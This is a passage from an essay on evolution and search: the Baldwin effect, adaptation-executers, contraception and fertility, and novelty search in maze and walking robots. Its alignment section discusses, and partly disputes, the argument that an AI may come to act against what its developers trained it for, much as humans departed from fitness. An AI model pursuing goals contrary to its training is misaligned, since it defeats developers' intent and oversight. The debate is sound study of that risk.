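Learning can also change what selection is able to find. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated his idea.

Each simulated organism has 20 genes, and each gene controls one possible connection in a neural network. Version 1 makes the connection, version 0 leaves it out, and version ? lets the organism switch it on or off itself. Of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible networks, only the one with all 20 connections is useful, so a network with 19 is no better than a network with none. The problem for selection is the same as in the Avida populations that were rewarded only for EQU.

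Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, sets out the numbers. The population has 1,000 members, and at the start a quarter of the genes are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are ?. Each organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at the settings of its switches and stops if it hits on the right network. If that takes g guesses, its fitness is

1 + 19 × (1000 − g)/1000.

An organism born with all 20 connections needs no guesses and has a fitness of 20. One that never finds the right network has a fitness of 1, and so does any organism with even a single 0, since it cannot switch on a connection that its genes leave out. For organisms without a 0, the average fitness follows from the formula:

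| Switches (all other genes are 1) | Chance that one guess succeeds | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no guess needed | 20 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 9 | 1 in 512 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.01 |

If organisms could not learn, only those in the top row would have a fitness above 1, and selection could not favor any organism over another until one of those appeared by chance. Learning turns this isolated fitness peak into a slope. An organism with ten switches does better than one with twelve because it usually finds the answer sooner.

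About three of the first thousand organisms had no 0, and Belew (1990) calculates in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture* that about two of these found the right network. Those two were enough for the population to start improving. According to Houghton (2024) in *Cooperation as well as learning*, the 0s vanished within about 20 generations. After 50 generations, 55% of the genes were 1 and 45% were still ?, so an average organism had 11 inborn connections and nine switches. Hinton and Nowlan's populations without learning never solved the problem. Yet offspring inherited only the switches, not the settings their parents had learned, so they had to guess again.

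Selection does little to replace the last few switches with fixed connections, because an organism with five switches already has a fitness of 19.4 out of a maximum of 20. For this reason Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that the original run showed only that selection favours learning. Baldwin had also claimed that behaviour which ancestors had to learn could become innate. Fontanari and Santos ran the simulation until all members of the population were identical. In 16.7% of runs, every organism ended up with all 20 connections inborn, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimated that without learning this would happen in about one run in ten million.

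How indispensable learning looks here depends on how the population without learning starts out. The estimate of one in ten million is for a population that starts with a quarter of its genes correct. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, started with half of them correct, and 17.2% of populations succeeded with no learning at all. Hinton and Nowlan had argued that mating would break up a good set of genes even if one appeared, but in these populations it spread quickly. Neither starting point is clearly the fair one, because it is not obvious what should replace a switch in an organism that cannot learn.

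Learning doesn't remove the need for a large number of trials either. A thousand organisms with a thousand guesses each can make a million trials per generation, about as many as there are possible networks. But a guess takes far less time and energy than producing a new organism. Belew also points out that Hinton and Nowlan's numbers are closely matched, since an organism with the average of ten switches has 1,024 settings to try and gets 1,000 guesses. According to Santos and colleagues, with 30 genes and the same number of guesses, even an enormous population would need more than a thousand generations.

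Hinton and Nowlan called their example extreme and unrealistic. Real genes don't control single connections, and the best network rarely stays the same for thousands of generations. Hinton and Nowlan concluded that the effect matters a good deal only if nature doesn't already provide gradual slopes. Santos and colleagues find no clear evidence of the effect in living things. The simulation therefore shows that learning *can* supply a missing slope, but not that brains or anything else evolved this way.

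### Drives as stand-ins for fitness

The simulated organisms can recognise the right network when they find it, and Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge that learning would be useless otherwise. A real animal also needs some sign that it has done well, and offspring come much too late to serve as one. An animal that eats fat in autumn may survive the winter and breed the next summer, but it cannot trace its young back to the meal.

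In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that evolved rewards bridge this gap because they come soon after an act and, in ancestral conditions, correlated with reproduction. Fat tastes good, so an animal only has to work out how to get more of it. Hunger, lust and curiosity are drives of this kind, but they don't determine how an animal will satisfy them in new surroundings. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes hunger, which is inherited, from the idea of opening the fridge to eat a slice of cheese, which a person comes up with himself.

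John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, concluded that organisms are adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximisers, and Yudkowsky later used the phrase. An adaptation-executer acts on the drives and habits that helped its ancestors reproduce, without calculating how to maximise its own fitness. This explains why people crave sugar even when it harms them and enjoy sex with contraception.

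Yudkowsky thinks an animal that simply wants to maximise its fitness is possible in principle, but gives two reasons why none evolved. The first is that fitness is a very abstract idea. Nobody had the concept of natural selection until the nineteenth century, and an animal that aimed at fitness without knowing what raises it would do badly. The second is that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. When planning did evolve, it was a smaller change to plan for food and sex than to replace every drive with one new goal. Both reasons are plausible, though the second is a historical reconstruction that nobody has tested.

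A chess program scores positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, so winning is represented in the program, and executing instructions is how it tries to win. Nothing in a hungry animal scores a meal by the number of descendants it will bring. This difference answers the objection that executing adaptations might likewise be how organisms try to maximise fitness, and that distinguishing the two confuses levels of description.

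A better objection is that people can reason about their goals as well as how to reach them. They go on diets, take vows of celibacy, and ask whether what they want is worth wanting. "Executing" suggests a spider spinning its web and describes these behaviors poorly. Someone could even decide to have as many descendants as possible, which would make fitness, or something close to it, an explicit goal, but hardly anyone does. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives a first-person example of someone who wants children but has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks, although he knows how selection works.

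The label is accurate if it means only that people don't have fitness as a built-in goal. That leaves open how far reasoning can take them from the drives they do have. A dieter who resists sugar, for example, may care about her health or about what others think of her, and those concerns may have evolved too.

### Who gets the credit for inventions

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, when an organism finds the right settings, what it has learned is lost when it dies. Belew added a crude form of culture that let one individual's knowledge reach others. He regards culture as a third adaptive system, alongside evolution and individual learning. It preserves what people have learned after they die, and it changes much faster than genes do.

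Animals can also benefit from one another without learning. Houghton put organisms with fixed genes into random groups of four, and counted a group as successful if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had the correct version. The average number of correct genes per organism rose quickly from 6 to 16. Progress then slowed because almost every group was already succeeding.

Three processes are at work, and how much each one explains an invention depends on who is being compared. The people who built ENIAC had almost the same genes as the people of 1844, so genetic evolution cannot explain why only the later group built a computer. The later group had vacuum tubes and another century of physics, learned from other people. Chimpanzees also have long childhoods and learn from their elders, so evolved differences in the brain are a large part of why humans built a computer and chimpanzees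 did not. Among engineers with the same training, one person's idea may explain why one team succeeded.

Deutsch takes the unusual view that selection favoured the brain because it preserved knowledge, not because it improved it. Long before modern humans, our ancestors made clothes and campfires, using knowledge that was not in their genes. To copy someone who cuts a groove in a piece of wood and fills it with dry kindling, a learner has to guess what each step is for, and Deutsch thinks this takes creativity. Yet for hundreds of thousands of years there was almost no progress. He infers that in a typical generation nobody benefited from innovation, so innovation cannot be what selection favoured. If he is right, creativity evolved for copying and was only later used for science, much as feathers evolved before they were used for flight.

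The inference is doubtful. Someone who improvises a shelter or outwits a rival gains from a new idea even if nobody copies it and archaeologists find no trace. Deutsch has a stronger case when he says that culture can stall. Ideas that people copy faithfully tend to last, and a society can ensure faithful copying by punishing anyone who tries something new. He believes prehistoric societies did this relentlessly, which would explain the long stasis, although there is little direct evidence of how they treated innovators.

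### Whether thinking is another kind of selection

Deutsch sees a deep difference between human thought and biological evolution. He says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". It also creates explanations, which can apply far beyond the cases that prompted them. A bird's genes build a wing that works in the air its ancestors flew through, but an engineer who understands lift can design one for the thin air of Mars. She can also reject a bad design by finding its flaw, while a harmful mutation disappears only when its carriers leave fewer descendants.

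On the opposing view, thinking is also variation and selection, only faster. Zador describes evolution as a reinforcement algorithm in which offspring are the reward, and learning as a second loop running inside it. People come up with ideas and keep the ones that seem promising, and evolved rewards influence what seems promising. Yudkowsky counts tastes for novelty, elegance and challenge among the products of selection, so even the pleasure of a good explanation would be an evolved drive.

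These views are more similar than they first appear. Deutsch's conjecture and criticism, which he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper, are variation and selection in a broad sense, although an informed person's guesses are much better than random mutations. He also calls the quest for understanding a search through a space of ideas. The views differ mainly on the criterion for success. Hinton and Nowlan's organisms have a fixed test, and learning only finds what passes it. Deutsch denies that people have a fixed test, since they can revise their standards as well as their ideas.

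A defender of evolved rewards can answer that people adopt a new standard only if it appeals to something they already care about. This is hard to refute, partly because if celibacy, mathematics and martyrdom all count as serving some evolved drive, no behaviour could count against the theory. Deutsch allows that a thinking program could be entirely deterministic, so he isn't claiming that choices have no causes. The two sides disagree about whether the rewards people are born with limit the aims they can come to hold, and nobody has found a way to test that.

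Curiosity shows why it is hard to test whether people choose new motives or only follow evolved ones. A child who wants to know how a lock works loses interest once she understands it, and may start to wonder about keys, then codes, then prime numbers. Her aim changes each time, and some of these aims would have meant nothing to her a year earlier. Deutsch could say she chose new motives, and Yudkowsky could say she followed one evolved drive, curiosity, throughout.

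## What contraception shows

A woman who takes a contraceptive pill is acting on her own aims, whether she chose them freely or they grew out of evolved drives. Those aims rarely include leaving as many copies of her genes as possible. Writers on evolution and AI use this fact to support two quite different conclusions.

Contraception supports two conclusions. The first is that a fixed criterion can produce behaviour that nobody would predict from it. Someone who knew only the rule of natural selection would be unlikely to guess that it would lead to animals that manufacture drugs to prevent pregnancy. This supports the argument from brains. The second conclusion is that behaviour need not serve the criterion that shaped it. Some AI safety researchers take this as a warning that a machine may act against what its developers trained it to do.

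The warning also depends on the factual premise that people who limit their families leave fewer descendants in the long run. Contraception would be just as surprising a product of natural selection even if small families turned out to increase fitness.

### Fertility and contraceptive use today

In 2021, 874 million of the 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49 used modern contraception, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Family planning/contraception methods* (2023). Global Issues' *Around 224 million women still don't access family planning* (2025) reports that the number of users has doubled since 1990. N-IUSSP's *Did you know?* reports that nearly 78% of women who wanted to avoid pregnancy in 2024 used a modern method.

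Demographers usually measure fertility as the number of children a woman would have if she experienced the current birth rate at each age. *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024) puts the world figure at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports that the U.S. figure has reached a record low of 1.6.

A rich country needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace its population. The world as a whole needs nearer 2.2, because more children die in poor countries. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity probably dropped below that level for the first time in 2026, according to their summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). The United Nations' central projection puts the drop two decades away, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates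 fall below the replacement rate for the first time*.

However, fitness depends on how many children survive, not just how many are born. A mother who has three children and raises all three does about as well as one who has six and loses three. Malani and Jacob found that the number of surviving children per woman stayed roughly constant while European birth rates were falling, until the era of the World Wars. Much of the historical decline in births therefore only offset the decline in child deaths. Lower child mortality cannot explain current fertility in Europe, where the number of surviving children per woman fell below two after 1975.

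### Whether small families pay off later

Even without contraception, having as many babies as possible is a poor way to leave descendants. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, points out that a "Darwinian demon" who reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used Finnish church registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries to follow women, their children and their grandchildren. They found evidence that the more children a woman had, the less well those children survived and reproduced.

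Some evolutionary researchers suggested that small modern families are the same strategy under new conditions. Parents with two children can give each more education and a larger inheritance. If this advantage passes down the generations, the family might eventually have more descendants than one that started with five. Several mathematical models showed that this could work, but for a long time hardly anyone had the data to test it.

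*Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested it with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. Hospital records and a census gave the social position of each person's parents and the number of children they had. National registers identified the descendants born by the end of 2009 and gave their school marks, education, income, marriages and children.

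Simply counting living descendants would favour families that have children young, because more of their later generations would already have been born. Goodman and her colleagues therefore estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect to have, and multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member. For example, a grandchild shares a quarter of the cohort member's genes, so a grandchild who can expect two more children adds 0.5 to the total. The total over all living descendants is the cohort member's estimated fitness.

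Small families did help descendants succeed socially. Cohort members who grew up with no more than one sibling had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. They also went to university more often and earned more. The benefits were largest in families that were already well off, and most persisted, though weaker, among the parents' great-grandchildren.

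They did not lead to more descendants. Grandchildren and great-grandchildren from the smaller families were no more likely to survive or marry, and did not have more children. Goodman and colleagues found that cohort members' estimated fitness rose in a nearly straight line with the number of children they had, with no sign of levelling off even in the largest families. Cohort members averaged 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximised their fitness.

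This is strong evidence against the idea that small families are a long-term investment in fitness, but it has limits. The study compares different people, and those who had many children may have been healthier or happier in their marriages, which could have hidden a disadvantage of having more. It also covers a peaceful and prosperous century in a country with a generous welfare state, so it cannot show whether inherited wealth would help a family line survive a famine. Goodman and her colleagues caution that they had no genetic data and that their cohort came from a single region.

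Other studies support the same conclusion. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites a 1995 study in which men with more children had almost proportionally more grandchildren. It also cites 2014 work by Brendan Zietsch and colleagues, which found that the same genetic influences affect how many children and grandchildren people have. If genes for large families harmed the next generation's chances of reproducing, the genetic influences on the two numbers should differ.

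### Drives in new conditions

If small families don't raise fitness, the most likely alternative is that evolved drives have different effects in modern conditions. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists several versions of this idea. In the simplest, which the paper calls adaptive lag, selection gave people a desire for sex but never shaped their minds to choose the best family size. Contraception then separated sex from reproduction, and selection has not caught up.

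This explains how people can have sex without having children, but not why they want so few. The Swedish cohort had about half as many children as their parents, although most of them started their families in the 1940s and 1950s, before the contraceptive pill. *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* concludes that short-term changes in income and prices cannot account for the decline in today's rich countries, and attributes it to "shifting priorities", with parenthood taking a smaller place in adult life.

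Goodman and colleagues describe a different mismatch, proposed by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. In the past, wealth and status helped people's children to survive and reproduce, so selection favoured people who wanted both for their families. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on making a child more successful, while nearly all children survive anyway. Parents who respond to the old drive will therefore keep investing in one or two children long after the extra investment has stopped producing more descendants. This predicts more social success with no gain in reproduction, as in the Swedish data.

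Kaplan's explanation may not apply worldwide. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that most of the recent fall has happened outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling. Of the 236 country-specific trends they estimate, 219 are downward and none is levelling off, and they say that no commonly cited mechanism can account for the pattern. They conjecture that modern life as a whole makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Small changes in how many children people want can then have large effects, because people can only have whole numbers of children. If half of all women stopped one child earlier, average fertility would fall from 1.8 to 1.3.

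The claim that drives misfire covers several explanations, and researchers haven't settled which drives matter most. But the Swedish results support the general claim in at least one modern society, because people there pursued goals that no longer raised their fitness.

### Whether people are aligned with fitness

In AI safety, a system is aligned if it pursues what its designers intended. Yudkowsky uses contraception as an example of alignment breaking down. In a passage that Sotala quotes, he says that human behaviour stayed aligned with inclusive fitness even after people took up farming. Then many new technologies, including contraception, arrived much faster than natural selection could respond, and many of the conditions that had kept behaviour aligned failed at once. He fears that an AI whose abilities grow quickly will depart from its training in a similar way.

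Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguishes two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (writing as So8res, 2022). The modest one is that people don't literally try to maximise their fitness and often give it up for other things. The stronger one is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be very good.

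Soares supports the modest claim with thought experiments. Suppose someone offered to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that did more for your fitness. Or suppose they offered to kill you now and turn your atoms into whatever would best spread your genes. A fitness maximiser would welcome both offers, but most people would refuse them. Soares also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children gave up their genomes and moved into silicon.

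These examples show convincingly that people do not ultimately want fitness, but they are less useful for judging how far ordinary behaviour departs from what would maximise it. Most parents never have to choose between their children and their children's genes, and someone who simply loves children may still leave many descendants. Soares answers that two aims which usually coincide can diverge when a powerful agent pursues one to an extreme.

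Sotala disputes the story about contraception itself. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, he argues that people limited their families long before modern contraception, often by killing or neglecting infants. Among the Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, parents disposed of about a fifth of their children. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry their young children and feed them for years, while farmers can soon put theirs to work, so farmers have larger families.

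Sotala concludes that selection gave people desires for sex, for children, for looking after children, and for many other things, and that people weigh these desires differently as circumstances change. He adopts Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth has made modern life more like foraging than farming, so people are returning to an older pattern. On this view, modern parents with one child are still pursuing what selection shaped their ancestors to pursue.

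This is evidence against the idea that the human mind acquired an entirely new set of drives around 1960, but it doesn't show that small families serve fitness now. A forager who could not carry two infants might have raised more survivors by keeping one, whereas the Swedish parents could have raised more children and had more descendants. A reader commenting on Sotala's essay points out that the same drives can be useful in one setting and harmful in another. Sotala accepts that behaviour may persist after its effects on fitness have changed, and that something similar might happen with a trained machine. He rejects the stronger claim that human history gives us reason to expect a machine's behaviour to become unrecognisable.

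He argued in part that most people still want children and that birth rates had been falling for only a short time. The figures from 2026 weaken the second point, but they don't show that people have stopped wanting children.

Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, replies instead that human numbers show evolution succeeded. There are about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, our closest relatives. If intelligence had turned us against reproduction, he would expect chimpanzees to outnumber us. Critics answer that natural selection has nothing to do with how many members a species has. It favours genes that increase their share of a population, and people who use contraception to have one child instead of four leave their genes with a smaller share.

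The critics are right that the criterion is relative gene frequency, but humanity as a whole cannot fail by it, because if some people's genes lose share, other people's must gain it. We can therefore use it to identify individuals who act against their own fitness, but not to judge whether the human species is a success or a failure. Cannell's count is relevant to a different question, whether the drives that selection produced have so far been compatible with the growth of the species, and they clearly have. Neither measure is what evolution "really wanted", because evolution, unlike an AI developer, wants nothing and cannot be disappointed.

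Some replies to So8res ask how many people try to maximise their fitness. Ben Pace suggests that with stored eggs and paid surrogate mothers, a determined woman today could have 50 to 100 children. Almost nobody attempts it. Shoshannah Tekofsky answers that such a woman would face condemnation and perhaps legal penalties, which might also damage her children's prospects. She also knows people who plan their lives around the number and quality of their offspring. Her objections show that reproducing on this scale might backfire, but they don't explain why so few people are even tempted.

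Quintin Pope, in the same discussion, doubts that the human case tells us much about AI. He argues that natural selection could change the brain's learning process and built-in rewards, but could not set people's values directly. Since our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness, selection could not favour rewards that would make people care about it. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts a neural network's workings directly, and an AI will probably have a concept of human values while it is still in training. James Payor replies that gradient descent, like natural selection, keeps whatever small changes improve the score, regardless of how the network gets its results. He adds that ancient people did have some idea of having many descendants and a powerful family.

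Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies a taste for sugar but supplies almost no energy. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that evolution was not trying to make animals that would keep maximising fitness in unfamiliar conditions, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. This difference is real, but its importance depends on how well developers can test a machine for conditions it has not yet encountered, which we cannot estimate from the human case.

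### Whether selection will reverse low fertility

People who want large families even when contraception is available tend to have more children than people who don't. If their children inherit that preference, natural selection should make it more common and eventually reverse the decline in fertility that seems to contradict selection.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Before the twentieth century, the heritability of fertility seems to have been close to zero. Collins and Page explain that selection tends to eliminate genetic differences that strongly affect reproduction, but new conditions can make other differences matter. For example, genes that affect how much people want children may have little influence on family size until people can easily choose not to have any.

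Estimates of the heritability of fertility in modern populations mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4. Fisher found that a woman had, on average, 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. From this he inferred a heritability of about 0.4. Later studies compared twins, and one in Denmark attributed slightly more than a quarter of the variation in fertility to genes.

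Collins and Page used heritability to project future birth rates. In their model, the change over one generation is

h² × (θ − f),

where h² is heritability, f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average family size from the children's point of view. Suppose four women have 0, 1, 2 and 3 children. The average is 1.5, but nobody grows up in the childless household and three of the six children grow up in the largest one, so θ is 14/6, or about 2.3. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility would rise by about 0.25 in the next generation.

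The model assumes a particular spread of family sizes, the Poisson distribution, for which θ is always exactly one more than f. Fertility in countries that have completed the shift to small families therefore rises by 0.3 children per generation, however low it is to begin with. By the end of this century, the difference from a model in which each country's fertility settles around a long-term average is large:

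| Births per woman, 2095–2100 | Long-term average | Heritable fertility |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that in the model, the number of children people want changes only through inheritance. The model implies that fertility is always rising in countries that have completed the demographic transition, which was not the case over the previous half century. They also show that inheritance need not lead to population growth, because some children of large families choose to have small ones.

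They illustrate this with two groups of women, leaving men out to keep the arithmetic simple. Women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters on average, and 80% of those daughters join the same group as adults. A hundred such women therefore have 120 daughters, of whom 96 join the high-fertility group. Women in the low-fertility group have 0.33 daughters on average, and a quarter of these daughters switch to the high-fertility group. Once the two groups reach a steady ratio, this adds fewer than three women for every hundred in the high-fertility group. The population therefore shrinks by a little over 1% per generation, even though daughters tend to resemble their mothers and the high-fertility group has more children than it needs to replace itself.

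The fixed 80% would be unrealistic for genes, because the chance of inheriting a variant depends on how common it is among possible mates. Arenberg and colleagues therefore also model populations in which transmission depends on how common the trait is, and some of these decline too. Which result is right depends on how closely children's fertility follows their parents' and on how many children the high-fertility group has.

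Fertility in high-fertility groups has been falling. Arenberg and colleagues compared how many children women born at different times had by age 30 in 48 mostly poorer countries. Women born later had fewer in all but two of the countries. The same was true in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a town. Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but fertility fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. A group can become a larger share of the population while its own birth rate falls below replacement.

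When birth rates had recently risen in a number of rich countries, *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* proposed that this was the start of a broad increase towards above-replacement fertility, but the forecast turned out badly. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) finds that much of the rise occurred because the postponement of childbearing slowed. When women delay having children, annual birth rates fall even if the women later have just as many, and the rates recover when the delay stops growing. Of 55 countries and territories whose fertility had dropped below 1.5 by 2006, 40 later saw a rise of at least 0.2, but 32 of those have since fallen back below 1.5.

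Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, avoid the problem of timing by counting how many children women have over their lifetimes. Where that number has fallen low, it has never rebounded. They expect low fertility to persist, though they consider future birth rates uncertain. One of the two researchers who developed the heritability model has since said, in a reply on Overcoming Bias, that it is a fair question whether fertility will return above replacement.

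Selection may still favor higher fertility even though fertility hasn't rebounded. World fertility fell by more than one child per woman between 1990 and 2024, roughly a generation. Even if selection were pushing it up everywhere by the 0.3 that Collins and Page assume, a fall that size would hide the effect. Fertility may be like the fur in Grafen's cooling climate, where selection keeps working but the environment changes just as fast. If conditions settled, people who still wanted large families might gradually become the majority. But new conditions may change which inherited differences affect family size, and selection would then have to start again with different genes.

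### Unanticipated, creative and contrary behaviour

The contraceptive pill is new and it works, so its invention was creative in the broad sense. Nobody could have predicted it from the rule of natural selection. Taking it can also lower a person's fitness. These three properties are separate, and other examples have only one or two of them.

Fertility treatment is as inventive as the pill and as hard to predict from the selection criterion, yet it helps people have children. A forager who abandons an infant because she cannot carry two may surprise an observer who expects evolution to favour every birth, but her act is not inventive, and it may raise the number of her children who survive. A craving for sugar can reduce fitness by ruining a young person's health. This involves no creativity, and anyone who knew about the craving could have predicted that it would do harm once sweets became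 cheap.

The argument from brains depends only on people having invented the pill, and it would be just as strong if every user ended up with more descendants. The Swedish family histories are evidence that behaviour can run against the criterion, and would be equally good evidence if people had kept their families small by abstaining from sex. Low birth rates alone prove neither point. If everyone had one child, no variant would gain on any other, and if child deaths fell as fast as births, parents would raise as many children as before.

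Contraception is a clear example of the human brain departing from the criterion that shaped it, but developers cannot infer from one example how often machines will do the same. The example also gives no reason to think that creative products are more likely to depart from their criterion than dull ones, since much the same kind of brain, shaped by the same criterion, invented both the pill and fertility treatment.

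## When rewarding a goal prevents reaching it

Contraception shows that the products of a fixed criterion can act against it. A fixed score can also fail much earlier, by leading a search away from what its designer wanted to find. Kenneth Stanley's case against objectives rests mainly on failures of this kind.

### A score that points the wrong way

Suppose a robot starts 10 metres south of the exit of a maze. One corridor runs straight towards the exit but ends at a wall 2 metres short of it. The only route out first goes 15 metres south. An engineer evolves programs to steer the robot and scores each one by how close the robot is to the exit when time runs out. A program that drives into the dead end finishes 2 metres away. A program that has found the start of the route out finishes 25 metres away, so it scores much worse and leaves no offspring.

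In this situation, called deception, moving towards a higher score leads away from the best solutions. Partial progress in the maze lowers the score, whereas in the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU it was simply not rewarded.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare deception to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To get free, they have to push their fingers together first. Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the more likely its score is to be deceptive. Engineers can get around this by rewarding a series of easier tasks that lead up to the goal, but only if they already know which tasks those are.

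Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve in a reasonable time, so deception defeats such algorithms by definition. To show that the score causes the failure, an experimenter has to change only the score and see whether the search then succeeds.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley did this with novelty search, an algorithm they introduced in 2008. It selects variants for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores progress towards a goal. In a maze it works like this:

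1. Run each robot and describe its behaviour in a few numbers, such as the coordinates of the place where it stops.
2. Measure the distance from this behaviour to those of the other robots in the population, and to those in an archive of earlier behaviours. The robot's novelty is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, where k is a number that the researchers choose.
3. Let the robots with the highest novelty reproduce, with mutations.
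4. Add a robot's behaviour to the archive if its novelty is above a certain threshold, and repeat.

If the distances to the nearest neighbours are d₁, d₂ and so on, the score is

novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k.

With k = 3, a robot that stops in a crowded dead end, 1, 2 and 3 cm from its nearest neighbours, scores 2. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, 50, 60 and 70 cm from its nearest neighbours, scores 60, even if the corridor leads away from the exit. As more robots stop in the corridor, the score for stopping there falls. Because of the archive, later generations also score less for returning to places that earlier ones explored. The program checks whether any robot has reached the exit, but only to determine when to end the search.

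Searching for new behaviours is much faster than trying every neural network. A huge number of different networks make a robot stop in the same place, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than networks. The easiest behaviours also run out. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways, and once the archive contains most of them, a robot has to stay on its feet for a while to do anything new.

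### The maze and walking experiments

Lehman and Stanley's simulated robots had six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the exit. They evolved the neural networks that steered the robots with NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Each run could test up to 250,000 robots, in a medium or a hard maze. They ran the method 40 times for each maze with each of three ways of choosing parents:

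| Basis for choosing parents | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the medium maze, selecting for closeness to the exit helped, but it took about 56,000 robots on average before one got out, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. In the hard maze, where robots have to take a much longer detour, selecting for closeness was no better than choosing parents at random. NEAT already protected unusual networks by limiting their competition with the rest, so keeping a variety of networks was not enough to overcome a deceptive score.

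The hard maze was designed to be deceptive, so it demonstrates deception well but is a poor guide to how common it is. In their chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley tested the methods on 360 randomly generated mazes, running each method ten times per maze. This time, evolved computer programs controlled the robots. Novelty search again solved significantly more mazes than either selection for closeness to the exit or random selection. But all three methods did worse as the route to the exit grew longer, and none could reliably solve many of the mazes whose shortest route was over 80 squares.

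They also evolved networks to control a simulated two-legged robot, which could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. Each trial ended after 15 simulated seconds or when the robot fell. One set of 50 runs selected for distance travelled, and another for novelty. The best robots from the novelty runs walked 4.0 metres on average, and those from the distance runs walked 2.9 metres. The farthest any robot walked was 13.7 metres in the novelty runs and 6.8 metres in the distance runs. In more than 40% of the distance runs, the search settled on a robot that took fewer than four steps, probably because lunging forward is an easy way to gain some distance before falling.

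The comparison is less controlled than in the mazes, because novelty search received the robot's position at every second, while the distance score used only the robot's start and end positions. Lehman and Stanley point out that they could not have added the extra positions to the distance score without favouring a particular style of walking. That is a fair reason, but some of novelty search's advantage may still have come from the extra information.

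### Choosing what counts as different

Novelty search needs someone to decide which differences matter. In the mazes, Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they stopped, a sensible choice when the aim is to get a robot to a particular place. This choice put some of their knowledge of the problem into the search, even though the novelty score did not use the exit's location.

They tested how much this choice mattered in the hard maze. When they described each robot by its distance from the exit, and so rewarded unusual distances, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. With this description, a robot in a dead end and a robot on the real route count as identical if they stop equally far from the exit. Novelty search's performance suffered little when the description instead consisted of 200 positions along the robot's path, or when it recorded only which square of a fairly coarse grid the robot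 stopped in.

Removing two of the maze's outer walls harmed novelty search far more. Robots could then leave the maze and stop anywhere in the empty space around it, and each new stopping place counted as novel. Novelty search found the exit in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for selection by closeness. Novelty search therefore depends on surroundings in which doing something new usually requires a useful skill. Walls ensure this for a robot in a closed maze, and gravity does for one learning to walk, but many problems have no such limits. Lehman and Stanley give the example of sorting patterns into classes, where a program could produce endless new wrong answers.

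### Whether novelty is an objective too

Novelty search also maximises a fixed formula. It always calculates average distance the same way, and robots with higher scores always have more offspring. So Lehman and Stanley arguably replaced a bad objective with a better one.

Lehman and Stanley answer that objectives traditionally describe an area that the search should reach, whereas novelty favours no area. A place's score drops after enough robots have been there. They are right that scoring novelty differs from measuring the distance to an exit, and that using one word for both would be confusing.

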